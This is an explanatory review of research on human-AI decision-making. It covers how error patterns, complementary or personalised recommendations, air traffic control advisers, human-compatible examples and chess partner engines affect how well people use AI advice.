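Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested how people use AIs that are equally accurate but fail on different cases. To find out which cases people find hard, they first asked 305 people to judge whether faces belonged to someone over 21, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether people on a speed date wanted to meet again. They then constructed artificial decision aids. The human-like aid failed where most people fail, the "anti-human-like" aid failed where most people are right, and another failed at random.

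A further 596 people each judged 50 cases. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid had been right, so they could build a mental model of the aid. For the other 25, they got no feedback but won or lost 10 cents on each answer.

Participants rated the human-like aid as more useful, more accurate and more predictable than the anti-human-like one, although both were equally accurate. When the aid disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 43% of the time if it was human-like and 26% if it was anti-human-like. But the human-like aid disagreed with them in only about 26% of cases, compared with 57% for the other. Participants therefore changed more answers overall with the anti-human-like aid, about 15 in 100, compared with 11.

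It also raised accuracy slightly more, though the difference was only just statistically significant and came from an exploratory analysis. Participants missed more of its potential benefit because they rejected much of its good advice.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues didn't test whether participants could predict the human-like aid's errors, so the predictability ratings don't show that they could. Participants' choices suggest they couldn't. According to the regression estimates, participants who disagreed with the human-like aid switched to its answer about 47% of the time when it was right and 34% when it was wrong. For the anti-human-like aid, these figures were about 36% and 12%. This gap was probably wider because the anti-human-like aid made its mistakes on easy cases, where people were confident enough to reject them without any mental model of the aid, while the human-like aid made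 its mistakes on cases where people were unsure themselves.

People may accept an AI more readily if it makes human-like errors, yet be no better at judging when to accept its advice. If the AI's errors differ from people's, each can correct more of the other's mistakes, but people may dismiss the AI because its mistakes look absurd. The experiment used extreme versions of both kinds of AI, and one trained on real data would probably fall between them.

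### Recommendations designed around what people know

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers tell users how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases, so that users don't have to learn its failures by trial and error. Developers can also choose to have the AI's errors fall on cases its users already handle well.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, tried this in a hiring game. Each of 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire 25 fictional applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job they wanted and on their personality type, labelled A to E. Participants saw the job, while the algorithm based its recommendations on the type. They also had a chart of how job and type combined, and a table of what the algorithm recommended for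 each type. Someone who made the best use of either the job or the type alone would be right 76% of the time.

The "predictive" algorithm recommended whatever was most often right for each type of applicant. It recommended hiring type E applicants because more than half of them were good, but only the engineers among them made that true. All engineers in the game were good, so participants could tell from an engineer's job that the applicant was good. Most of the other type E applicants were bad.

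The "complementary" algorithm therefore ignored the engineers and recommended against hiring type E. On its own it would be right only 72% of the time, versus 76% for the predictive algorithm. But many of its mistakes were about engineers, and participants could easily override those. McLaughlin and Spiess also tested a version of each algorithm that made no recommendation for types B and C.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
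|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Predictive | 76.2% |
| Predictive, silent on types B and C | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |
| Complementary, silent on types B and C | 80.1% |

The complementary algorithm was less accurate alone than the predictive one but led to better decisions. The version that gave no recommendations for types B and C could have helped even more. A perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with it, but real participants made about five. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people do worse when the algorithm is too complicated.

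Participants' understanding of the algorithm seemed to matter. Before they started hiring, participants who had an algorithm answered three questions about how it worked. The 585 who answered all three correctly did better with the three more complex designs than with the predictive algorithm. The 376 who got at least one wrong did as well as the others with the predictive algorithm, but they did no better with the more complex designs.

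This comparison was not randomised, so people who answered correctly may have been more careful or better at such games. They also answered after learning which algorithm they would use. If the questions about the complex designs were harder, those questions would have filtered out more of the weaker participants in those groups. The result fits the idea that people need a good mental model to benefit from complementary advice, but it doesn't show that teaching the other 376 participants how the algorithm worked would have helped them.

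In the game, the designers knew exactly what participants could see. A real employer usually doesn't know everything its managers know about an applicant, but may have records of their past mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess derive a rule for this situation. Suppose people are at least *κ* times as likely to follow a recommendation when they would otherwise be wrong as when they would otherwise be right. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the algorithm should consider recommending the opposite of people's usual decision when they are wrong in at least

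1/(1 + *κ*)

of the cases where they make that decision.

For example, when participants hired type A applicants without an algorithm, 43% of the hires were bad. If people are no more likely to follow advice when they need it than when they don't (*κ* = 1), the threshold for recommending against hiring is 50%, so the algorithm should make no recommendation. If they are twice as likely (*κ* = 2), the threshold is 33% and it should recommend against hiring. The right design therefore depends on how well people can already tell good advice from bad. The employer can't learn this from records of decisions made without the algorithm, so it would have to test recommendations on its managers.

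### What one success suggests about other tasks

The algorithms above each do one task, so a user can learn their failures from a few dozen cases or a short table. A language model can attempt almost any task, so each user sees only a tiny sample of what it does and has to guess how well it does on the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalisation function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's belief that it can answer another.

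People are better at predicting from one task how a person will do on another than they are at predicting this for a language model. Someone who can solve a difficult physics problem can usually also do the arithmetic in it, but a language model may not have the same combination of abilities. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an earlier study in which participants predicted performance on one task from performance on another, and did well for people but poorly for language models. In related work, Dreyfuss and Raux found that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for the model.

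The 2025 paper adds an effect it calls self-projection, in which people expect the AI to choose as they would. Ibrahim and colleagues warn of a broader mistake, in which users see that a model is versatile, assume it is competent at everything, and miss the areas where it is weak. Mistakes like these can make people's work worse, as in an experiment cited in the 2025 paper, where professional consultants with access to GPT-4 did worse on a task that was beyond the model's abilities.

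*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* reports that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse than a less capable one on the tasks people choose to give it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10, and a task the person does without the model scores 0. A weak model is right on 98% of routine letters and 50% of contracts. A stronger one is right on 99% of letters and 80% of contracts.

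The weak model's failures on contracts are obvious, so people use it only for letters and gain 0.78 points on each. People are impressed by the stronger model's answer to a difficult legal question, so they use it for contracts too. They gain 0.89 points on each letter but lose 1.20 on each contract. Over one letter and one contract, they score 0.31 points lower than they would with no model, even though the stronger model is better than the weak one at both tasks.

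That study measured how people, on average, generalised from a single question. According to the study, their generalisations would probably change as they learned more about language models. The models have also changed since 2024. A user who learned then that chatbots make mistakes in simple arithmetic may now check sums that no longer need checking and miss newer kinds of error. To warn users of such changes, a developer could give the old and new versions the same questions and publish the kinds of question on which the new one does worse.

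There is still little evidence on which patterns of error people learn best. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, notes that few earlier studies had compared them. The question is harder for language models than it was in the assembly-line game, because users must first work out which tasks are similar for the model. A contract and a letter may look different to a lawyer, yet the model may fail on both for the same reason, such as misreading a date.

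## Recommendations that match a person's own way of solving the problem

Many problems have several good solutions, and a person may reject sound advice because they would have solved the problem differently. An AI could avoid this by learning how each user prefers to work and recommending solutions to match. Westin's doctoral thesis on air traffic control, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), is named after its main subject, the match between a machine's solution and the one the person would have chosen. Several earlier tools for keeping aircraft apart had failed because controllers would not accept their advice.

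### Two aircraft on crossing paths

Controllers must keep cruising aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Westin describes two aircraft of the same type that are approaching each other at right angles and at the same speed, so that they would meet at a single point. A controller who changes only their headings has four main options:

- turn aircraft A to pass behind B
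- turn B to pass behind A
- turn B to pass in front of A
- turn both slightly.

Under international rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right gives way. But controllers often say they would turn one aircraft behind the other, because they can then stop watching the pair. Others would turn both, which shares the detour more fairly. Passing in front adds distance and probably needs more monitoring, but can be done safely.

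An algorithm might choose any of the four, depending on how its designers weigh distance, fuel and other factors. Controllers also want to limit their own workload. Since no single standard defines the best solution, a controller and an algorithm can choose different solutions without either being wrong.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

To test whether a match matters, researchers would ideally use a machine that solves conflicts exactly as a particular controller does. Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst had no such machine, so they used recordings instead. Their project, MUFASA, was part of a European programme to modernise air traffic control. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland took part, three of them trainees at the end of their training. The experiment had four steps:

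1. In the first week, controllers resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Each of four traffic situations appeared four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points so that controllers wouldn't recognise the repeats.
2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into scripted advice.
3. In the final week, the controllers faced the same disguised conflicts with what they believed was an automated adviser. Half of its recommendations were the controller's own earlier solutions. The other half were solutions by a colleague who had moved a different aircraft or moved it in a different way.
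4. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each recommendation, and then rated how far they agreed with it.

| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average time to respond | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Agreement, in standard deviations from the average | +0.23 | −0.23 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions. However, the amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, perhaps because they had less time to look for an alternative when traffic was heavy.

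The researchers had told controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. The experiment therefore measured how willing controllers were to accept workable advice. It couldn't measure how well they told workable advice from wrong advice, because none of the advice was wrong.

Controllers also rejected their own earlier solutions in 64 of 256 cases. They might have been biased against automation, or the display might not have made the advice clear enough. They might also have changed their minds about how to solve the conflict.

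### Do controllers have a style to match?

Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these explanations with fourteen Swedish controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015). The nine trainees in the group accepted 14 of 18 matching recommendations and 12 of 18 non-matching ones, a difference of two decisions that was far from statistically significant. Giving the trainees a more detailed display of the safe options didn't change how often they accepted recommendations.

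The other five were experienced controllers, who accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of matching. Some of them said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told the controllers that some of the advice came from a controller and some from automation. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the solutions attributed to a human as safer and more like their own than those attributed to automation, although the solutions were the same.

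Westin's thesis then examined how consistently all thirty controllers had solved the repeated conflicts by hand. It counted a controller as consistent if they made the same choice at least three times out of four. It applied this test to several descriptions of a solution, such as whether the controller moved one aircraft or both, and whether the aircraft they moved passed in front of or behind the other. Every controller was consistent by at least one description, but few were consistent in details such as whether they turned an aircraft left or right. In one MUFASA conflict, only one controller in sixteen was consistent at that level.

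Making the same choice three times out of four is a lenient standard for consistency when there are only two options. Someone who chose between "in front" and "behind" by tossing a coin would meet it 62.5% of the time, so about ten of sixteen such people would look consistent. In the four MUFASA conflicts, the numbers who met it were 8, 10, 12 and 13. The five experienced Swedish controllers provide better evidence of personal styles, since all of them were consistent on this choice. Four usually sent the aircraft behind and one usually in front. But five people are too few to show how common such styles are.

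Consistent choices don't always reflect a personal style. In one MUFASA conflict, all sixteen controllers consistently had the same aircraft pass ahead, which the angles and speeds favoured, so the same advice could have suited them all. Personalised advice is useful only when people are consistent in their own choices and differ from one another.

Inconsistency is therefore a plausible reason why controllers rejected their own solutions. A recorded solution may be what a controller happened to do that day, and they may not like it when they see it again. The display can also affect what they prefer. Some of the Swedish trainees used speed changes more often with the more detailed display, so advice based on their solutions with the simpler one may no longer have matched their preferences.

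### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, tried to produce matching advice with machine learning. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe experiments with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand, six situations repeated six times each. Several weeks later, they supervised an AI agent that managed the traffic and recommended a heading change when two aircraft came into conflict.

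The recommendations came from three kinds of model. The group model was a neural network trained on all the controllers' solutions at a site, with the Italian data added for the Swedish experiment. The optimised model did not use controllers' preferences and learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The personal models were meant to learn from each controller separately, but there was too little data, so the researchers built them from patterns in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. Like MUFASA, the experiment therefore tested advice fitted to a person, but not an AI that had learned the person's style by itself.

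The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much the display showed about the advice. Controllers saw only a line for the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation. They could accept the advice or change it, and in Sweden they could also reject it. Each site used two conflicts, and the type of advice that controllers agreed with most varied between them:

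| Conflict | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|
| Italy, first | Higher for optimised than for personal or group |
| Italy, second | No overall difference between the three |
| Sweden, first | Higher for personal and optimised than for group |
| Sweden, second | Higher for personal and group than for optimised |

In the first Italian conflict, controllers who saw only the heading line even rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. Either the personal models left out something that mattered to controllers, or six solutions were too few to show a stable preference.

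The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy, it came early and aimed to keep the aircraft about 7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came later and aimed for more than 10. Controllers tended to respond better when the advised distance was close to the one they usually chose. For example, when controllers saw the full explanation in the second Italian conflict, the half whose usual distance was closer to the advice typically left the advice unchanged, while the other half typically changed the distance by 2.6 nautical miles. But many of these comparisons were not statistically significant, and one significant result was in the opposite direction.

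Transparency had no significant overall effect, and in some cases acceptance and agreement were highest when transparency was lowest. The written explanation stated the distance the advice aimed for, so controllers who preferred a different distance could easily see the mismatch. Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help people decide whether advice suits the situation, which may lead them to accept it less often.

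Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the results into design guidelines. They suggest personalising advice to a controller's preferred separation distance. They also conclude that controllers don't need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. The experiments support only the narrower claim that controllers may need less explanation when they already like the advice. But controllers can like advice that is worse than the alternative, and they would then need an explanation to find that out.

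### Matching the answer and matching the reasoning

Westin distinguishes a match in product, where the machine and the person reach the same solution, from a match in process, where they reach it in the same way. Suppose a controller and an algorithm both turn the slower aircraft behind the faster one. The controller does this so that the pair needs no more attention, while the algorithm does it to save fuel. If a third aircraft makes the turn use more fuel, the algorithm may wait until the last safe moment, while the controller still wants to act at once. The controller would not have expected this difference from their earlier agreement.

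MUFASA matched controllers' solutions but not their reasoning, since no algorithm produced the advice. Westin suggests that people who see their own solution infer that the machine reasoned as they would have, and so find the advice easier to understand. People make similar inferences about colleagues, whose reasoning they can't observe either. But the inference can be wrong. Building a system that also matches controllers' reasoning is hard because they struggle to explain how they choose.

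Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, matched a model to one part of how people solve the problem, their judgement of which cases are alike. In case-based decision support, a system helps a person classify something new by showing similar examples. The model represents each image as a list of numbers and treats images with nearby numbers as similar. Training a model only to tell butterflies from moths teaches it to separate the two groups, but nothing in that training makes it place a butterfly near the moths that people would confuse it with.

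To teach a model what people find similar, Liu and colleagues showed online workers a reference image *r* and two others, and asked which looked more like it. They collected 4,000 such judgements for butterflies and moths and 2,000 for chest X-rays. They then trained the model to minimise

*λ* Σ[−ln *p*(*y* | *x*)] + (1 − *λ*) Σ max(*d*(*r*, *a*) − *d*(*r*, *b*) + 1, 0).

The first sum is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to *y*, the correct label of image *x*. In the second sum, *a* is the image people chose, *b* is the one they didn't, and *d* is the distance between two images in the model. The penalty in this sum is zero when *b* is at least one unit farther from the reference than *a*. Liu and colleagues set *λ* to 0.5, which gives the two sums equal weight.

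They tested the resulting "human-compatible" model on people without medical training. For each new image, participants saw one example from each class and chose a class themselves, without seeing the model's prediction. The table shows how often they were right:

| How the examples were chosen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| At random from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest in each class, standard model | 60.5% | 63.8% |
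| Nearest in each class, human-compatible model | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The standard model classified over 97% of the images correctly in both tasks, but for butterflies and moths, its examples helped people less than random ones did. This suggests that an accurate model can still choose poor examples if it measures similarity differently from the way people judge it.

Participants in the X-ray experiment scored 79.1% with the human-compatible examples, but would have scored about 97% by copying the standard model's answers. Examples like these are more useful to people who know things the model doesn't, but the experiment did not test such people.

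In simulations by Liu and colleagues, matching people's judgement made little difference when people looked only at features that didn't distinguish the classes. The simulations used two fictional insect species from earlier research, which differed in head and body size but not in tail length or texture. When a simulated person judged similarity by all four features equally, the human-compatible examples raised accuracy to 100%, from 92.9% with the standard model. When the simulated person looked only at tails and texture, the two models gave almost the same accuracy, 75.9% and 75.3%. Liu and colleagues also got better results when they removed human judgements that conflicted with the correct classes.

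Similarity is only part of how people decide. Keswani and colleagues more recently proposed that an AI's reasoning as a whole should resemble its user's, which is the idea of cognitive alignment described earlier.

### Whether matching advice adds anything

If an AI recommends only what a person would have done anyway, its advice changes nothing, however often the person accepts it. Suppose an unfamiliar solution would shorten a flight by 3 nautical miles compared with the controller's usual one. If controllers accepted such solutions as often as they accepted colleagues' solutions in MUFASA, they would save about 1.7 nautical miles per conflict on average.

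Matching advice may also repeat a person's mistakes. A controller who habitually leaves too little room between aircraft would get advice to do the same, and might take it as confirmation. None of the air traffic experiments tested this, because their advice was meant to be safe. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people switched to an aid's answer more readily when its errors resembled their own, which gives some reason for concern.

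Westin replies that matching advice can still save time and effort, because the controller doesn't have to work out a routine solution before approving it. The evidence for this is thin. Controllers in MUFASA responded a second faster to their own solutions than to a colleague's, but they didn't rate the scenarios as any easier. In MAHALO, workload ratings differed between the types of advice in only one of the four conflicts. Neither experiment measured how much effort controllers saved by having advice.

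Advice that matches a person's usual approach could also make them more consistent. Westin points to models that learn how an expert weighs the evidence and then apply the same weights every time. These can be more reliable than the expert, whose judgement varies with tiredness and mood. A controller might also benefit from a reminder of what they usually do, if their usual solution is a good one. Designers could include only the strategies that work well, but such models can't account for anything their designers left out, such as an unusual request from a pilot.

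The best reason to match a system's advice to a controller's own way of solving problems may be to build early trust. Controllers may not use a new system until they trust it, and can't learn whether it deserves trust until they use it. Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose that a system should at first give advice close to what the controller would do, and gradually introduce better solutions as trust grows. It could eventually teach controllers to improve. They did not test this proposal, and their experiments were too short to show how trust develops over months of use.

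The proposal is also risky because matching can increase trust regardless of how well a system performs, as Westin acknowledges. Controllers who accept advice because it looks familiar would also get little practice judging unfamiliar advice, and they would need that practice once the system began to depart from their habits.

Personalised advice can also make teamwork harder. Controllers hand traffic over to one another, and whoever takes over has to understand the plan. If each controller's adviser reinforces that controller's habits, colleagues may find the plans harder to follow. Westin notes that some workplaces train people to work alike for this reason.

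Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that a system look for the best solution, adjust it to the person's preferences where feasible, and explain any recommendation that goes against them. A model of the controller's preferences would then be useful even when the system recommends a different solution. For example, if a controller usually turns one aircraft behind another, the system could explain that this turn would lead to a conflict with a third aircraft, and recommend turning the other aircraft in the pair instead.

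## Recommendations that a less skilled person can carry through

A controller who accepts an unfamiliar solution still has to manage the resulting traffic. The club player considering AlphaZero's queen move had the same problem. Hamade and colleagues note that people routinely take an engine's move as a recommendation and then find they can't follow it up. Knowledge at Wharton's account of research on AI advice also says the risk comes after the advice, since the decisions people make with it often improve.

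Suppose a player has to choose between a sharp move and a quiet one. The sharp move gives a 70% chance of winning if the right follow-up comes next and 20% if it doesn't, and this player finds the follow-up 30% of the time. The quiet move gives 62% or 50%, and the player finds its follow-up 80% of the time. The player's chances are then

sharp: 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35%

quiet: 0.8 × 62 + 0.2 × 50 = 59.6%.

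An engine that evaluates moves as if it will play the rest of the game itself will recommend the sharp move, because it scores that move at 70 and the quiet move at 62. It would need to estimate how likely this player is to find each follow-up to identify the quiet move as the better choice for them.

### An engine that plays like a person

Hamade and colleagues took that knowledge from Maia, a program trained to predict human moves. *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes that superhuman engines don't necessarily predict what people will do, so Maia's developers trained it on tens of millions of online games between people of a given rating. Maia gives a probability for each move that such a person might make, and plays without searching ahead. Most of the experiments used Maia 1100, which imitates players at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all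 skill levels with one model.

The strong program was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero. Hamade and colleagues used a small version with a limited search and estimate its rating at about 3050, well above any human's.

### Two team games

They paired strong programs with Maia in two games. In both, each side has a strong partner and a weak one, who share the same pieces.

In the "stochastic tag team" game, a coin flip before every move decides which partner plays it, and the partners can't consult. The strong partner therefore has to leave positions that the weaker partner, Maia, can handle, just as a self-driving car must be ready to hand over to its driver at any moment. The teams played two games with each sequence of coin flips, swapping colours between them, so that lucky flips favoured neither team.

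In "hand and brain", a chess variant that people also play, the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia (the hand) chooses a move with a piece of that type. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks a weaker move that suits his partner better.

The opposing team was always Leela with an identical copy of Maia, so any difference in results came from the strong partners. Hamade and colleagues built three of these:

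- The **tree agent** searches ahead using only Maia's own predictions and evaluations. It needs no strong engine.
- The **look-ahead agent** simulates what the other players would do next and uses Leela to evaluate the resulting positions.
- The **attuned agent** is a copy of Leela with further training on a set of 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as partners.

The look-ahead agent applies the reasoning of the opening example. In the tag-team game, it considers the next two moves, one by each team. Write 1 if the strong partner makes a move and 0 if Maia does, with the opponents' move first. The four possible sequences are equally likely, so the agent picks the move *m* with the highest value of

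¼ [*w*₀₀(*m*) + *w*₀₁(*m*) + *w*₁₀(*m*) + *w*₁₁(*m*)],

where *w* is its team's chance of winning after that sequence. In hand and brain, it picks the piece type *p* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*m* | *p*) *w*(*m*),

where *P*(*m* | *p*) is the probability that Maia plays *m* when told to move a piece of type *p*. Suppose the best knight move gives an 80% chance of winning, but Maia would find it only one time in five and otherwise play a knight move worth 30%. Naming the knight is then worth 40%, and the agent would prefer a bishop whose likely moves are all worth 55%.

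### Weaker engines, better partners

Hamade and colleagues measured results by win share, the fraction of games won, counting each draw as half a win. Each match had 1,000 to 10,000 games.

| Strong partner | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Look-ahead agent | 66.5% | 55.0–56.5% | 14.0% |
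| Attuned agent | 55.0% | 55.0–56.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The ranges are cases where the paper gives two slightly different figures. The look-ahead agent's result in ordinary chess is for its tag-team version.)

The teams with each of the three agents beat Leela's team, although Leela easily beat each agent one-on-one. The tree agent was the best brain, even though it almost never took a point from Leela in ordinary chess. Skill-compatibility is therefore distinct from strength, and a developer who selects an adviser by how well it performs alone may choose the wrong one.

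In the last row, a team of two Maias lost badly even though the partners were as similar as two programs can be, so Leela's much greater strength cannot be the only reason it was a poor partner for Maia. In hand and brain, Maia scored 40% against Leela's team when it played without a brain, so adding a brain with Maia's own skill and habits made its results worse.

### Helping a partner and exposing an opponent

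To find out how the agents won, Hamade and colleagues used Leela to estimate how much each move reduced a team's chance of winning. In the tag-team games, the look-ahead agent lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with 1.16 for Leela. But the agent's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia partner. The agent therefore lost 0.21 points more per move than Leela, while its partner lost 0.84 points less than Leela's partner, a difference four times as large.

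That gap could come from the agent making the game easier for its partner, which Hamade and colleagues call helping, or harder for the opposing Maia, which they call tricking. To measure tricking, they compared the opposing Maia's errors immediately after the agent's moves with its errors immediately after the partner's moves. The opposing Maia lost 1.38 points more after the agent's moves. Leela's moves had no such effect on the agent's partner.

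The measure of helping was how much the partner gave away on its next move, after one by the opponents. If Leela had moved in between, the partner gave away 1.88 points less when the agent had made the team's previous move than when the partner had made it itself. If the opposing Maia had moved in between, the difference was 0.61. The tree agent also showed both tricking and helping, but the attuned agent showed only tricking. The tree and attuned agents also influenced the Maias over longer stretches of the game, apparently by steering the game towards positions that suited their partner. The look-ahead agent, which considered only two moves, did not have this longer-range effect.

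Hamade and colleagues then built one version of the look-ahead agent that only tried to trick the opposing Maia and another that only tried to help its partner. The tricking version scored 62.5% and the helping version 57.0%, compared with 66.5% for the original. A doctor or teacher who takes advice usually has no weak opponent to trick, so the helping version's score better indicates what this approach might offer them.

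The hand-and-brain games also show that a team can succeed without its weaker partner making better decisions. Only the look-ahead agent led its hand to better moves than the hand would have chosen unaided, by about 0.3 points. The tree agent won most often, but it made its hand's moves about 0.2 points worse. It seems to have won by leading the other team to make worse moves. When the tree agent changed the hand's mind and the hand played the move the agent had intended, the opponents lost 4.8 points on their next move, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same.

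### Partners the agents did not know

The results so far overstate the agents' ability, because the agents had either trained with Maia 1100 or included a copy of it. Hamade and colleagues also tested them with other partners.

Agents built for Maia 1900, which imitates much better players than Maia 1100 does, still beat Leela's team when their partner was Maia 1100. But the attuned agent built for Maia 1100 fell to 37.5% in hand and brain when its partner was Maia 1900. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents built for weak players take more risks to set traps, which backfires when a stronger player avoids them. If so, overestimating people's skill is safer than underestimating it in this game, though the reason may not apply where there is no opponent to trap.

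They also used programs that imitate particular Lichess players. With 23 such partners, a look-ahead agent that used the general Maia model nearest the partner's rating had a median score of 53.3%, and was clearly ahead of Leela's team with 18 of them. For two other players, the researchers replaced the general model with a model of the individual. The agent's score rose from 57% to 68% with one player and from 53% to 66.5% with the other. These large gains support personalised advice more strongly than the air traffic experiments did, perhaps because the agent used the personal model to predict what its partner would do next, while the air traffic advice only copied what the controller had done before.

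Finally, they weakened Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, until it played about as well as Maia 1100. Agents built for Maia then lost when partnered with the weakened Stockfish, scoring 44%. The two weak programs were about equally strong but made different mistakes, so an adviser can't judge from a rating alone what a person can carry through.

### Tests with human players

The weak partners in all these experiments were programs imitating people. Maia follows the brain's instruction every time. A person might do worse than Maia by losing confidence after a strange move, or better by learning their partner's habits, neither of which Maia does. The strong partner in the tag-team game also plays about half of the moves, whereas someone who asks for a single recommendation has to play the remaining moves alone.

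Hamade and colleagues call experiments with human players the natural next step, but there seems to be no published test of their agents with human partners. The closest study is *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), in which 21 members of a chess club played hand and brain with Maia as their partner, set to the level of an intermediate club player. Before each move, the participants chose whether to be the hand or the brain.

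Participants mostly kept their role, and played worse after switching. They may have switched when the position became difficult, so this doesn't show that switching did harm. In interviews, many said that naming the piece gave them more control than choosing the move. People who feel this way might resist an engine that always named the piece, however well its choices suited them. The study didn't compare Maia with a stronger partner or with one designed to be compatible, so it can't show whether either would have helped.

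Other researchers have tested human-like programs as opponents. *Maia-2* reports a randomised trial on Lichess in which people asked for a rematch after 41.2% of games against Maia-2 and 40.3% of games against the original Maia. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested Allie, a program that adjusts how far it searches ahead. Against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. Programs can evidently play at a person's level, which a compatible adviser would need to model, but playing an even game does not show that a program can give good advice.

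### Tips learned from an optimal strategy

Hamade and colleagues adapted the strong partner to the weak one. The alternative is to give people advice that helps them play better themselves. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2025) develops a method for finding such advice and tests it on people.

Their method looks for a single rule of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". It starts from records of how people have played, and from the optimal strategy, which a computer learns by trial and error. For each situation *s* and action *a*, the computer works out *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the total reward from taking that action and then playing perfectly. It then goes through the recorded games and asks how much each candidate tip would have improved them. The best tip *ρ* is the one with the highest average, over the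 recorded games, of

Σ *Q*\*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ^*ρ*),

where *a*ₜ^*ρ* is the action that the tip prescribes at step *t* if it applies, and the person's own action if it doesn't. A tip scores well if it corrects mistakes that people actually make and that cost them a lot. A rule that people already follow gains nothing, even if it is essential to good play.

For simplicity, this calculation assumes that people who follow the tip will face much the same situations as before. A tip might instead lead them, like the stranded chess player, into unfamiliar situations where they make new mistakes. Bastani and colleagues saw no large shift of this kind in practice, but only an experiment could show whether people could use the tips.

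The method was tested with a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. For each burger, the workers have to chop the meat, cook it, and then plate it. The chef is fast at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. The player often has to decide whether to give a worker an unsuitable task or leave them idle.

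Some participants played three rounds with the full staff, while others played two rounds with the full staff and then four without the chef. In all, 2,328 online workers received either no tip or one of three tips: the algorithm's, the one that earlier players most often recommended, or one from a simpler method that copies frequent actions in the optimal strategy regardless of how much they matter.

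| | Full staff | Without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's tip | "Chef should never plate" | "Server should cook twice" |
| Earlier players' tip | "Strategically leave some workers idle" | "Server should cook once" |
| Simpler method's tip | "Chef should chop once" | "Sous-chef should plate twice" |
| Fewest steps possible | 20 | 34 |
| Average in last round with algorithm's tip | 22.5 | 37.1 |
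| Perfect last round with algorithm's tip | 35% | 19% |
| Perfect last round in the other groups | 24–29% | Under 1% |

In both versions, participants who got the algorithm's tip finished the last round significantly faster than any other group. Without the chef, they did as well in their first round as participants with no tip did in their fourth.

The simpler method's tip for the kitchen without a chef was correct, because the sous-chef plates twice in the optimal strategy. Yet participants who received it did worse than those with no tip. Plating comes late in the game, when little remains to change, and the tip didn't address the bottleneck, which was cooking. These human participants had the same difficulty as the chess player. They could do what the tip recommended without knowing how to arrange the rest of the work around it.

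By contrast, having the server cook twice frees the sous-chef to plate later, and participants given this tip worked that out for themselves. They also became more likely to have the server chop once, another part of the optimal strategy that no tip mentioned.

Many participants resisted the algorithm's tip at first. The server is slow at cooking, and they had just learned in the earlier rounds to keep it away from the stove. More people followed the earlier players' tip, which seemed sensible though it was wrong. But the share who followed the algorithm's tip more than doubled over the four rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), includes participants' comments. One participant ignored the tip because it seemed counterintuitive, tried it after running into trouble, and did better. Another could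 not work out how to use it and called it a bad tip.

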